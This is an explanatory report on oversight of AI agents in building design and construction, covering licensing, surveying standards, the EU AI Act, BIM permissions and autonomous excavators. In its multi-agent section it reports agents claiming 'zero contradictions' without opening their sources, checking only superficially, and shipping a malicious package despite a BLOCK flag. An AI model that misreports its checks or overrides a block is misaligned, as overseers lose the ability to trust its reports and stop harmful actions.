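Despite these gaps, a solver should decide which designs pass inside a design loop. It applies the same limits to the fifteenth version of a frame as to the first, which few people would do, and the LLM judges that worked without its results accepted more bad designs than good ones. A well-tested verifier can replace a human checker for the arithmetic and the comparison with limits.

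It cannot replace the person who decides what to calculate. The best time to confirm the loads, supports and dimensions is before the loop starts, as in the preview by Luo and colleagues, because an error then makes every later result misleading. The engineer also needs to examine the accepted design, mainly to compare the checks the software ran with those the project requires. An engineer who did this with PE-Loop's designs would have noticed that nothing had enforced the beam rule.

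That comparison is practical only if the software keeps a usable record. Luo and colleagues' system cites the relevant clause when a design fails one of its detailing checks, but its database holds only two Chinese standards. *StructureClaw* (2026) goes further and tests whether the files an agent leaves behind form a consistent chain of evidence that a computer can run. Such a record lets an engineer trace a column size back to the load that determined it, but doesn't show that the load was correct.

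Luo and colleagues also want a qualified engineer to keep the final judgement and remain responsible for the design, which is close to what US licensing law calls responsible charge. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues measured how often an engineer would catch a wrong load or a missing check. Luo and colleagues say their system takes 5 to 12 minutes to complete a design, including the user's replies, compared with about two hours by hand, which leaves the engineer time to look for such errors.

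## The professional who must answer for a design

In the United States, the law requires a licensed engineer to be in responsible charge of engineering work that could affect public safety. Being in responsible charge means, roughly, that the engineer controls the work and can answer for the decisions made in it. The engineer has the same duty whether a trainee or an AI agent drew up the design.

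### Control, signatures and liability

US states and territories license engineers through their own boards. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes a model statute for legislatures to adopt or adapt. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering or surveying work. According to Samsami, the August 2025 edition is more specific and requires engineers in responsible charge to fully understand and control the work and be able to answer questions about how they made their decisions.

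An engineer can sign a design, check it and be liable for its failure without controlling it. In the model law, a signature is a name or mark that an engineer makes to verify or authenticate a document. It ties the engineer to the document but doesn't show how much the engineer knew about the design. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) records that the model rules accompanying the statute have required a digital signature to become invalid if any data in the document changes. If an AI agent adjusts a drawing after the engineer has signed it, the engineer has to sign again.

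Checking means comparing a design with the requirements it should meet. A colleague, a city's plan reviewer or a solver can check a frame without having had any control over how it was designed.

Liability determines who pays if a structural frame fails. Under *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code, responsible charge "does not refer to the concept of financial liability", so an engineer there could be in responsible charge while an employer or insurer pays for the mistake. The definition in the Alabama Administrative Code's *330-X-2*, however, includes legal responsibility for the work.

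### How an engineer shows control

Under the California Code of Regulations, engineers show their control over a design by answering questions about it. These could concern the design criteria, the methods of analysis, the selection of materials and systems, or the economics of alternative solutions. The engineer has to show that they made the decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and knew enough about the project to do so. They don't have to defend each decision as if in court.

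Oregon judges responsible charge by a professional's conduct. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the acts that count as evidence of it, such as establishing the method of work, setting quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing calculations and correcting errors.

North Carolina Construction News' *Law* reports that engineers in North Carolina must accept full responsibility for the work and must also be able to demonstrate this, partly by keeping calculations, drawings and other records. The state board removed the word "employee" from its rule, its counsel explains in an article the board published (NCBELS, 2024), but engineers still may not seal a document (stamp it with their official mark) unless they directly controlled and personally supervised the work. The rule now depends less on who employs the drafter and more on the engineer's control, which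 makes it easier to apply when the drafter is software.

North Carolina also limits the work an engineer may take on. In its training material, the state's transport department tells engineers to practise only in areas where they are competent and to leave other disciplines to a qualified licensee (NCDOT, 2026). AI agents make this limit more important, because an engineer who has only ever designed drainage can use one to produce a plausible tower frame.

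### How early the engineer must be involved

The definitions disagree on whether an engineer can answer for a decision that they only reviewed and approved, which matters a great deal for AI agents. California allows this. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and to either make the engineering decisions or direct and control the people who make them.

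PE-Loop chooses a building's walls and columns without human intervention. A Californian engineer who first sees the finished frame could, in principle, study it closely enough to approve the main design decisions with adequate knowledge, but would probably be involved too late to meet NSPE's standard. The engineer could come closer to meeting it by fixing the loads and the type of structure before the run and reviewing each layout change that the LLM proposes.

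A rule notice in the Florida Administrative Register requires engineers to be able to review a design at any time during its development, and to have personal knowledge of the technical abilities of the people doing the work. An engineer learns a trainee's abilities by working beside them. The rule concerns people, but if a board applied the same idea to software, the engineer would need to know how well a particular agent performs with a particular LLM. In the PE-Loop tests, the coding agent Codex did far better with one LLM than with another. An engineer who had come to trust Codex with the first LLM would know very little about how it performs with the second.

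### What professional bodies ask of people who use AI

In *Policy Statement 573* (2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers says that the civil engineer must keep responsibility for planning, design, building, operation and maintenance. It adds that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer. The statement sets no procedure and does not specify how closely engineers should examine an agent's work.

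NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has reinforced the definition of responsible charge across its case evaluations. NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) lists the use of AI in engineering practice among the topics of five new cases.

According to Samsami, the federal National Bridge Inspection Standards require a highway bridge's owner to provide at least one qualified team leader, who must be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. She found no mention of artificial intelligence, drones or automated methods in the text. An owner may therefore use software to look for cracks in photographs, but cannot send a drone in place of the team leader. On her account, though, the rule covers the team leader's presence more than their reasoning, so they could spend all day at the bridge and still copy the software's rating.

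One motion that NCEES prepared for its August 2026 meeting would give engineers more of this work by adding the "condition assessment and evaluation of structures" to the model law's description of engineering practice. The task force behind the motion distinguishes condition assessment from routine inspection. It rates the judgement required as high and the danger to the public from poor work as high to severe. Another motion would define a seal as representing that the professional is in "responsible control" of the document, whereas the 2023 edition defines a seal only as a symbol, image or list of information. Either change would apply only in states that adopted it.

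#### The surveyors' standard

RICS, the surveyors' professional body, has a much more detailed professional standard. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It applies when an AI output has a material effect on a surveying service, for example when software recommends which part of a building a surveyor should investigate for a fault.

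A surveyor must then decide whether the output is reliable and record the decision in a document that states the assumptions, the main concerns and the reason for each, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose. A qualified, named surveyor must write the document or supervise its writing, and must accept responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor decides that nobody should rely on the output, they must tell the client in writing.

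The duty is lighter for software that produces outputs in bulk. Firms remain accountable for every output, but they need only examine random samples at regular intervals. Pullinger and Rowlands do not set a sample size, and small samples often miss errors. Suppose 2 percent of a system's outputs are wrong and a surveyor examines 20 of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the surveyor would have to examine about 149 outputs, and would still need to recognise the error.

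The standard also requires firms, before buying a system that will materially affect their services, to ask the supplier in writing about matters such as the training data and the supplier's liability. If the supplier does not answer, the firm must record the resulting risks in a register and review the register at least quarterly. The firm must also tell clients in advance, in writing, when and why it will use AI.

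In a later article, *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*, RICS argues that surveyors must use their judgement to frame the work at the input stage as well as take responsibility for the result. This fits the evidence from structural design, where a wrong load makes every later check misleading.

### High-risk systems and Article 14 in the European Union

European law gives more responsibility to the companies that make and use AI systems. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including some in employment and critical infrastructure. Machinery also has its own EU regulation.

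A system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their performance at work.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

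- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires that a person have the means to step in, and the means they need depend on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It generally does not require anyone to approve each output in advance.

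None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the start for Annex I systems by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 requires the software's maker to give a person some power over it, but does not make that person professionally answerable for the result. Responsible charge makes an engineer answerable but places no duties on the software's maker. An engineer would benefit from both, but Article 14 usually does not apply to structural design because Annex III has no entry for designing buildings. A European engineer who uses an agent like PE-Loop therefore cannot count on Article 14 to provide an override or a clear account of the system's limits.

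### Five agents bought as one platform

Only 11 percent of respondents to RICS's 2025 survey named regulatory and legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI, making it the lowest-ranked barrier. Samsami takes this to mean that firms have not examined their legal position, but some may have examined it and been satisfied. In her August 2026 preprint, she works through a hypothetical case in which a contractor repairing highway bridges buys one AI platform from one supplier and uses five of its agents.

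| Agent | What it does | Samsami's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Specification compliance | Reviews specifications and other documents | Transparency duties only |
| Bridge inspection | Assesses structural condition from images | Outside the EU's high-risk tier, but subject to US inspection rules and responsible charge |
| Workforce allocation | Assigns crews and scores subcontractors | High-risk, with no exemption |
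| Site safety | Looks for missing protective equipment and infers operators' fatigue | High-risk, and possibly prohibited in part |
| Forecasting | Predicts schedule and cost | No duty under any law she reviewed |

Her main conclusion is that a firm should classify each function separately, with a date and a named owner, instead of classifying the product once. The wording of the AI Act supports this, since its duties depend on what a system is for. Some of her classifications are less certain.

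Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention bridges or inspection, so Samsami's reading is sound for software that rates a bridge every year or two. Her reading is weaker for software that monitors a bridge continuously and closes it to traffic when a sensor detects movement. A regulator could reasonably call that a safety component in the operation of road traffic. She is right that the gap is odd, because a civil engineer would probably consider condition assessment the most safety-critical of the five functions. The NCEES task force's rating of the danger to the public supports this view.

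A workforce allocation agent is high-risk if it assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or evaluates their performance. Samsami says the agent is high-risk "without argument", but a program that sends the nearest available crew to the next pour may do neither. The rule on profiling protects natural persons, so it can apply to scoring a self-employed electrician but not to scoring a subcontracting company.

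**Site safety.** The same distinction applies to cameras that check for helmets. A camera that keeps a record for each worker evaluates workers, but one that only reports "someone at the east gate has no helmet" may not. Samsami treats the fatigue module as the more serious problem, because Article 5(1)(f) has banned inferring emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. She considers it unresolved whether the exception covers fatigue detection in an equipment cab. However, recital 18 of the Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, and it gives systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers as an example. Recitals explain a regulation and are not binding in the way its articles are, but this one makes a ban on ordinary fatigue detection unlikely. A module that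 also inferred anger or stress would be more likely to be banned.

**Specification compliance and forecasting.** These two agents have few or no duties, but that is little evidence of their reliability. Samsami cites tests in which commercial legal research tools gave false answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries, even though they retrieved source documents before answering. The tools predate today's models, but a specification agent does a similar job, and a misquoted clause could end up in a contract.

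The case also combines laws that rarely govern the same project. The US bridge rules do not apply to a bridge in Portugal, and the AI Act generally does not apply to a crew in Ohio unless someone uses the system's output in the EU. Under EU law alone, the inspection and forecasting agents would both fall outside the high-risk tier, leaving four positions instead of five. Samsami says that a contractor who classified the whole platform once would get four fifths of it wrong. If the only question is which agents are high-risk, calling the whole platform high-risk would be wrong for three of the five, because she classifies the other two as high-risk.

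### A lateral system the engineer cannot explain

Suppose an AI agent designs the frame of a fourteen-storey office building. For the lateral system, the walls, cores or braces that stop wind and earthquakes from pushing the building too far sideways, it chooses a central core and one concrete wall near the east side. The design passes every automated check. The engineer confirms the loads, reads the solver's report and seals the drawings. When the client asks why the wall is on the east side, the engineer can say only that the software put it there and the design passed the checks.

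The frame may be safe, but an engineer who cannot answer questions about its design has a problem with the licensing rules. The California Code of Regulations gives the selection of systems as an example of what an engineer should be able to discuss. North Carolina expects answers detailed enough to demonstrate knowledge of the work. Samsami points out that such an engineer is exposed under licensing law even if nobody has broken a rule about AI.

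The engineer needs an independent reason why this layout suits this building, and does not need to know what happened inside the model. If asked, the agent would give fluent reasons for its choice, but they may not describe what caused it. Human designers also sometimes choose a layout out of habit and find the reasons later.

A single wall on the east side stiffens that side, so a sideways push also twists the building. The twisting moment equals the force multiplied by its distance from the centre of stiffness. If the wind pushes with 2,000 kilonewtons along a line 4 metres from that centre, the moment is 8,000 kilonewton-metres, and the west side moves further than the east. Two smaller walls placed symmetrically would remove most of the twist, but might block windows on the west side. An engineer who has run both layouts through the solver can explain why the single wall is acceptable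 or replace it.

PE-Loop stops when it finds a layout with a column size that works, and does not compare that layout with others. The engineer may therefore have no honest explanation for the layout except that it passed. The LLM also sometimes alters layouts that do not need changing, so the final design might include a wall left over from the search that serves no purpose the engineer would recognise.

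Most column sizes in such a design don't need this treatment, because the fact that the next size down failed the check fully explains the choice. The engineer should focus on the few choices that no check determines, especially the layout. They could also choose the lateral system themselves before the run and let the agent size the members, which would satisfy even NSPE's stricter standard for the choice of lateral system. Trying a second layout would take only part of the time that such software saves.

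### Answerability and blame

The argument for relying on answerability is that it works even if nobody can predict how the software will develop. A board can question an engineer about a lateral system whether it was designed with a slide rule or by an AI agent. Because their licence is at stake, the engineer has a reason to check the design closely and a legal ground for refusing to seal it. The European Construction Industry Federation takes a similar view. Samsami reports that it opposes new layers of liability where existing law is enforced, provided that human experts can trace and audit how a firm used AI.

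Samsami is much more doubtful about human oversight. Drawing on research into government algorithms, she argues that rules requiring a person to review software often give responsibility to someone who lacks the information, time or standing to exercise it. The review then makes the system look legitimate without controlling it. For example, a firm might buy a design agent, promise clients a frame in a day, and have a junior engineer sign the drawings. The supplier will not explain how the agent chooses layouts, and the engineer's manager sets the deadline, but the engineer is still held responsible if something goes wrong.

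Defenders of responsible charge can reply that this engineer is not in responsible charge, because the doctrine requires control and anyone without it must refuse to seal the design. They are right about the law, and the need for control makes responsible charge stronger than a bare requirement for "human review". But the junior engineer must still either risk discipline by sealing the design or defy an employer by refusing, which is close to the original objection.

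A better reply is to give duties to the people who hold the power. RICS requires firms to question suppliers and keep a risk register, and Article 14 will require providers of high-risk systems to build in ways to override them. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026), a trade report on research from an association of American engineering firms, says that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work whether or not they use AI. But it also says that managing the risks takes legal, personnel and executive staff as well. Samsami would also have firms state their review capacity as a number that an auditor can compare with the volume of output.

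Whether an engineer can answer for a design is therefore a good test of whether they control it, but making them answerable does not give them control. Their employer has to give them time to try another layout and the authority to reject the agent's. The records that North Carolina already requires could help a board judge whether the engineer had any real influence over the building, if those records include the alternatives the engineer tried and the proposals they turned down.

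## Permissions and hand-offs between software agents

An engineer responsible for a design needs to know what changes software has made to it. Many projects keep the design in a building information model (BIM), a shared digital model from which the team takes drawings and quantities. If AI agents also work in that model, people control the design largely by deciding what each agent may read and write.

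Read permission limits the information available to an agent. If an agent can open the architect's model but not the foundation drawings, it cannot tell that a column stands on a pile. Samsami argues that write permission limits how far an agent's errors can spread. Giving an agent wide write permission is riskier when it can read only part of the project.

### Moving a column

Suppose an architect asks an agent to move a column 600 millimetres to widen a corridor. The move lengthens a simply supported beam from 6 metres to 6.6. Under the same load per metre, the beam's sag grows with the fourth power of its span, so it increases by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. A beam that sagged by 20 millimetres now sags by about 29, which exceeds a limit of 1/250 of the span, or 26.4 millimetres.

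The seriousness of this mistake depends on what the agent may do with the column.

| What the agent may do | What has changed when it finishes | How a person can stop or reverse the move |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest the move | Nothing | Ignore the suggestion |
| Edit a private copy | A file that nobody else uses | Delete the copy |
| Edit the shared model, with an undo history | The model that everyone works from | Undo the move and warn anyone who has used it |
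| Send the change to fabrication | The fabricator's order, and soon the steel | Cancel the order, if there is still time |

For most design work, it suits an agent to work in a private copy of the shared model. The agent can move a column, run a solver, find a failing beam and deepen it before anyone else sees the change. A person then approves the merge. But the copy goes out of date, so after a week the column's new position may clash with a duct that someone else has moved.

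When an agent edits the shared model directly, oversight depends on people reviewing the change afterward. This can work where mistakes are easy to fix, as they are in PaintCopilot. But undoing a change restores only the model. If an agent moves a column, a duct contractor exports a drawing at ten o'clock, and the architect undoes the move at eleven, the contractor still has a drawing with the column in the wrong place.

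Undo menus usually reverse the latest change first, so undoing an early change means undoing the later ones too. A version history, which keeps dated copies of the whole model, is more useful for an error found days later. Restoring an old copy would discard everyone's work since then, so it is usually better to look up the old position of a misplaced column, for example, and move it back by hand. Neither tool can reverse a change once a fabricator has cut the steel, so changes need approval before they go to fabrication.

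### What design software lets an agent do

In April 2026, Autodesk released a preview of Autodesk Assistant, a chat agent built into Revit, its widely used building information modeling (BIM) program. In the announcement's example, the agent responds to a prompt by creating a floor plan for one level, applying a template, tagging the rooms, repeating the work for two more levels, laying out the sheets and exporting them as PDFs (Autodesk, 2026). The announcement describes no approval step between the prompt and these actions.

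In its hands-on test, *Revit 2027*, BIMsmith found that the Assistant shows each tool on screen as it runs and that changes appear in the model in real time. BIMsmith also reports that all the tool groups are on by default. The user therefore consents to the task as a whole and then supervises it.

Autodesk strengthened users' supervision of the Assistant in Revit in June. *What's New in Revit 2027.1* (Escalante, 2026) describes a Stop button, a log of when each tool ran and whether it failed, and an "AI" prefix in the Undo menu that distinguishes the Assistant's changes from the user's own. None of these controls can recall a PDF that the user has already emailed to a contractor.

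Outside agents such as Claude can connect to Revit through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. Brumm (2026), in *Introducing the Revit Public MCP Server*, lists seven tools in Autodesk's official connection, which let an agent find open models, search them, read an element's data, select elements, zoom to them, open a view and export it. Brumm calls the tools read-only and says that Autodesk plans to put editing tools on a separate server so that users can control what an agent may change. This separation is sensible because a firm could install the read-only server without the editing one. However, the export tool writes files to the user's computer, so an agent with "read-only" access could produce an outdated plan that someone builds from.

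Autodesk's help page *Revit Public MCP Server (Tech Preview)* says that users can edit parameters in bulk, which conflicts with the server's "read-only" label. The page discusses using MCP tools inside the Assistant, so it may be describing what the Assistant can do, not the server. The difference matters because a parameter edit can change a column's recorded material without moving the column. A firm should test the server on a copy of a model before relying on the label.

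Other add-ons can also widen an agent's permissions. In a test reported in AEC Magazine's *Giving AI actual write access in Revit*, Revit's built-in AI could not modify geometry, but Claude could through MCP and pyRevit, a third-party scripting tool. Brumm encourages users to run the official server alongside community-built ones. An agent's write permissions therefore depend on all its connections, since an agent with one read-only connection may still be able to write through another.

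Autodesk gives agents more freedom in Fusion, its 3D program for designing and manufacturing products, than in Revit. In its April release notes, Autodesk (2026) lists a Fusion server that lets agents create and modify 3D geometry, whereas the Revit server can only inspect a model. The entry does not specify which actions need the user's consent. The program that runs an outside agent may ask the user before each action, but that setting is not part of Fusion.

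The Assistant in Fusion can add users, reassign work and edit permissions in bulk, according to an Autodesk product page. Editing permissions is more consequential than editing geometry, because one mistake can change what many other people and agents can write. A firm could reasonably let an agent reshape a bracket without approval but require approval for every change to permissions.

### Errors that pass from one agent to another

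Permissions limit what an agent can change directly, but its errors can spread further when another agent uses its output. For example, an agent that can only read documents can pass a wrong number to an agent that can edit a structural model. Samsami points out that each agent may have a competent owner while nobody is in a position to see the second agent treat the first one's error as fact.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of such failures. It covers 1,642 traces, which are full records of a system's run, from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts examined about 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes. An LLM then labelled the full collection. The table adds up the paper's figures for the individual kinds.

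| Class of failure | Share of failures | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%) |

Samsami cites this work as evidence that a substantial share of failures arises at the hand-off. The figures support her, but less strongly than the 32 percent suggests, because that class includes cases where an agent reasons one way and acts another, which is a failure of that agent alone. Without those cases, the class falls to about 19 percent. Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounts for 6.8 percent, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 percent, and withholding information for less than 1 percent.

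The percentages are also approximate. In a test against expert labels, the LLM was 94 percent accurate overall but missed 23 percent of the failures the experts had marked. Most of the traces came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and none of the tasks involved a building.

Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents did only superficial checks, even when instructed to be thorough. One chess program passed review because it compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task improved one system's success by 15.6 percent with the same underlying model.

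Newer models have not removed the problem. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private files, much like the architect, engineer and contractor on a project. The study found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only where the system's rules forced them to. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after accepting another agent's quotations without opening any of the four.

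Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated labelling, which may have missed some checks, and they make no claim about how often each failure occurs. Even so, a firm should not assume that a capable agent will question what it receives.

Agents that work in a fixed sequence may be especially prone to relying on earlier results without checking them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This is a single case, but structural work often uses the same kind of sequence, with one agent reading the documents, another analysing the frame and a third drawing it.

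### One wrong load

A specification might require a floor to carry 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre in offices and 7.5 in a plant room, which holds heavy equipment. A document-reading agent could take the figure from the wrong row and record 2.5 for the plant room.

The analysis agent uses that record to size a 6-metre beam that supports a strip of floor 3 metres wide. If the floor itself weighs 4 kilonewtons per square metre, the total load on the beam is (4 + 2.5) × 3 = 19.5 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest bending moment in a simply supported beam is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* the span, which gives about 88 kilonewton-metres. The agent chooses a beam that can resist 100 and reports a margin of +0.12. With the correct load, the moment would be about 155 and the margin −0.55. (These figures leave out the safety factors that building codes add.)

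The drawing agent then draws the beam and copies the floor load into the notes. Anyone who compares the drawing with the calculation will find 2.5 in both, but this agreement doesn't confirm the load, because both figures come from the same misread row.

Samsami argues that the interface between two agents needs its own owner, just as construction projects appoint a coordinator when more than one party is involved. Here, a named engineer would own the hand-off between reading and analysis, and the analysis agent could not use a load until that engineer had accepted it. The software would show the engineer the recorded value, the room and the original row of the specification together, so the 2.5 would appear beside a row that gives 7.5 for plant rooms.

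A person responsible only for the hand-off from analysis to drawing could catch a beam size copied incorrectly, but would probably miss an incorrect load used in the analysis, because the drawing would still match the analysis. Each load therefore needs checking against its source when it first enters the system.

The owner also needs the power to stop the work. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, an agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) similarly argues that checks at the boundaries between components have to reach someone who can act on them.

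A large building has thousands of design values, and an engineer who had to accept each one would soon stop reading them. Software can compare exact copies, such as the beam size in the analysis and on the drawing, so the engineer should focus on loads, spans and material strengths. Each acceptance should cover only one version of the specification, so that a revised load goes back to the owner. Another agent could make the first comparison if the software forced it to reopen the specification, though it might misread the same row.

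### From the building model to a robot

The last hand-off in digital work is from the building model to a machine. *Building Information Models to Robot-Ready Site Digital Twins (BIM2RDT)* (Akhavian, Amani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prepare a building model for robots. A four-legged robot scans the site, and software uses the scan to turn the building model into a digital twin, a virtual copy that reflects current conditions. The updated twin is supposed to provide the routes for the robot's next missions.

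The BIM lists the objects the software should look for. An LLM shortens a label such as "Steel_I-Beam_W12x26_A992" to "steel I-beam", and an image-recognition model looks for that object in the robot's pictures. The software then has to position the digital object where the real one stands. A standard method, iterative closest point, pairs each point on the digital object with the nearest scanned point, moves the object to reduce the distances, and repeats. This method can produce a wrong result, such as an upside-down tripod.

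Akhavian and colleagues therefore add a penalty for tilting. Their method looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that minimise:

½ Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* ‖*b<sub>i</sub>* − (*R r<sub>i</sub>* + *t*)‖² + γ(1 − cos θ)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is a point on the digital object, *b<sub>i</sub>* is the matching scanned point, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight given to that pair. The angle θ measures how far the object leans from upright, so the penalty is zero for an upright object and 2γ for one that is upside down. GPT-4o-mini helps set γ by estimating, from the object's name, how strongly the software should favour an upright position. This is a hand-off between a language model and a geometric program. If the scan is poor, a high γ could make a barrel that has fallen over appear upright in the twin.

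The researchers tested the method in four scenes. Compared with the standard method, it reduced the typical alignment error by 88.3, 9.7 and 64.3 percent in three scenes and increased it by 2 percent in the fourth. The paper's headline range of 64.3 to 88.3 percent omits the two weaker results. But in the fourth scene, the new method placed a tripod the right way up where the standard method had turned it over, and the error figure does not capture this improvement.

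Akhavian and colleagues also had the software place a traffic cone, a barrel and a crate in the twin to match a real scene. In a separate demonstration, a wearable sensor measured the vibration from a worker's tool. When the daily exposure reached the warning level of 2.5 metres per second squared, the software recorded the event in the building model and created a task for a safety instructor to step in.

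The paper provides evidence that a robot's scan can update a building model. Generating robot instructions from that model is still a proposal, because no robot was shown following a route planned from the updated twin. The experiments took place in controlled settings, and trials on active building sites remain future work.

The proposal makes someone responsible for the hand-off. Akhavian and colleagues recommend treating the digital twin as a "coordination aid", not as the contractual record of what stands on the site, unless a quality-control team formally verifies a particular snapshot. They also suggest that surveyors measure fixed points on every floor so field engineers can check the robot's estimate of its own position.

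Those independent measurements would matter if an agent had moved the corridor column in the shared model after a crew had poured the concrete. A scan would show that the column was 600 millimetres from its position in the model, but not which position was wrong. Someone would have to check the model's version history and the approved drawings before changing the model or sending a robot to work from it.

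## Supervising autonomous machines on building sites

An excavator following a faulty plan can dig the wrong hole within minutes, and it can injure anyone who comes too close. When nobody is in the cab, the operator supervises the excavator instead of driving it, sometimes from a distance and sometimes while looking after several machines. A supervisor can deal with many of the problems on a site, but a person at a screen usually reacts too slowly to prevent a collision.

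### How a driverless excavator works

Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced in August that its excavators were working without operators at a water treatment plant in Nevada, on a large earthwork site in Texas, and on a project for Zachry Construction that involves 1.2 million cubic yards of soil (about 920,000 cubic metres).

After the site manager sets the plan, the machine senses its surroundings with lidar (which measures distances with laser light), GPS and motion sensors, according to *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras*, a report from the Spanish technology site Xataka. An "end-to-end" machine-learning model turns these readings into movement. Such a model is trained to handle every stage from perception to motion, whereas many robots use a separate program for each stage. Engineers can test separate programs one at a time, so it may be harder to find out why an end-to-end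 model moved a machine badly.

Bedrock says its excavator stops if a person or an unauthorised object gets too close, and waits until the area is clear. The company's chief executive, Boris Sofman, told Construction Dive that the machine also stops if it detects a fault, and that it works alone only in approved conditions. If it gets stuck, it calls for help.

These are the company's own descriptions. In its announcement, Bedrock says that a year of supervised testing has "proven their readiness", but it doesn't give the machines' stopping distance, the rate at which their sensors miss people, or the number of times human supervisors had to intervene. During the test period, Bedrock's technology chief, Kevin Peterson, told the Association for Advancing Automation that the company was still validating its system for detecting and avoiding collisions. The tests were large, though, and Equipment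 World reported that supervised machines had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of material at the Phoenix site.

The machines do a fairly narrow range of work so far. Peterson told Oitzman that they mostly clear earth, cut and fill, and make rough cuts ahead of more detailed work. The announcement describes same-day installation on a contractor's existing excavators, but Oitzman reports that Bedrock currently deploys only new machines that it has fitted out and tested at its headquarters.

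Bedrock calls these machines "fully autonomous", although Xataka reported in October 2026 that a person still supervises them and can intervene. The two descriptions are compatible under ISO 17757, the international safety standard for such machines. Its first edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), defines autonomous mode as one in which a machine performs all the safety-critical and earthmoving functions of a defined operation without operator interaction, though an operator may still give it a destination. The definition covers who controls the machine during the operation, but doesn't specify who chose the operation or who is on call.

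### Machines that people start, accompany or check

A similar kit from an unnamed American start-up gives the operator a larger role. *Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, a 2023 case study from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes how excavators fitted with the kit dig long, repetitive trenches at places such as solar farms. A trained operator decides where the trench goes and sets a geo-fence, a digital boundary that confines the machine to its working area. The operator must then start both the excavator and the digging. After that, they can stay in the cab or watch through a remote interface, and can take control at any time.

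An operator who starts the machine approves the whole trench in advance, not each movement of the bucket. This approval is most useful if the operator first checks things the machine may lack information about, such as whether the crew has left the area and whether the geo-fence matches the drawings. Bedrock does not say whether anyone has to be near its excavators when they start.

The trenching system's operators train for two to three weeks, and everyone else on the site gets a safety briefing, partly because geo-fences are invisible. Some digging still needs a driver. EU-OSHA notes that in city streets full of pipes, a skilled operator can feel the resistance of a water line that the machine's sensors might miss.

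The humanoid robot Douglas needs a different kind of oversight because it mainly collects information. The British contractor Tilbury Douglas uses the robot, which is 130 centimetres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, to look for defects and hazards and to record progress. According to Construction Management's *‘With any AI you need human oversight’*, people check the robot's reports and supervise its movements. Douglas walks by itself only in a test area at a Birmingham site. Elsewhere, a handler with an emergency stop button accompanies it.

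People need both the handler, who protects them from the robot, and a check of the reports, which protects them from false statements about the building. A reviewer can reject a photograph that shows no defect, but may not notice that Douglas never photographed the cracked wall.

Other companies offer machines that can switch between these arrangements. Gravis Robotics, a Swiss firm, sells a tablet-based guidance system called Copilot that shows an operator the planned terrain and any buried utilities recorded in its site file. It also warns the operator when someone enters the work zone. Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026) describes a trade-show demonstration in which a volunteer used Copilot to direct an excavator, which then dug a trench autonomously. The demonstration is good evidence that the controls are simple, but someone who can use them may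 not know whether it is safe to dig in a given spot.

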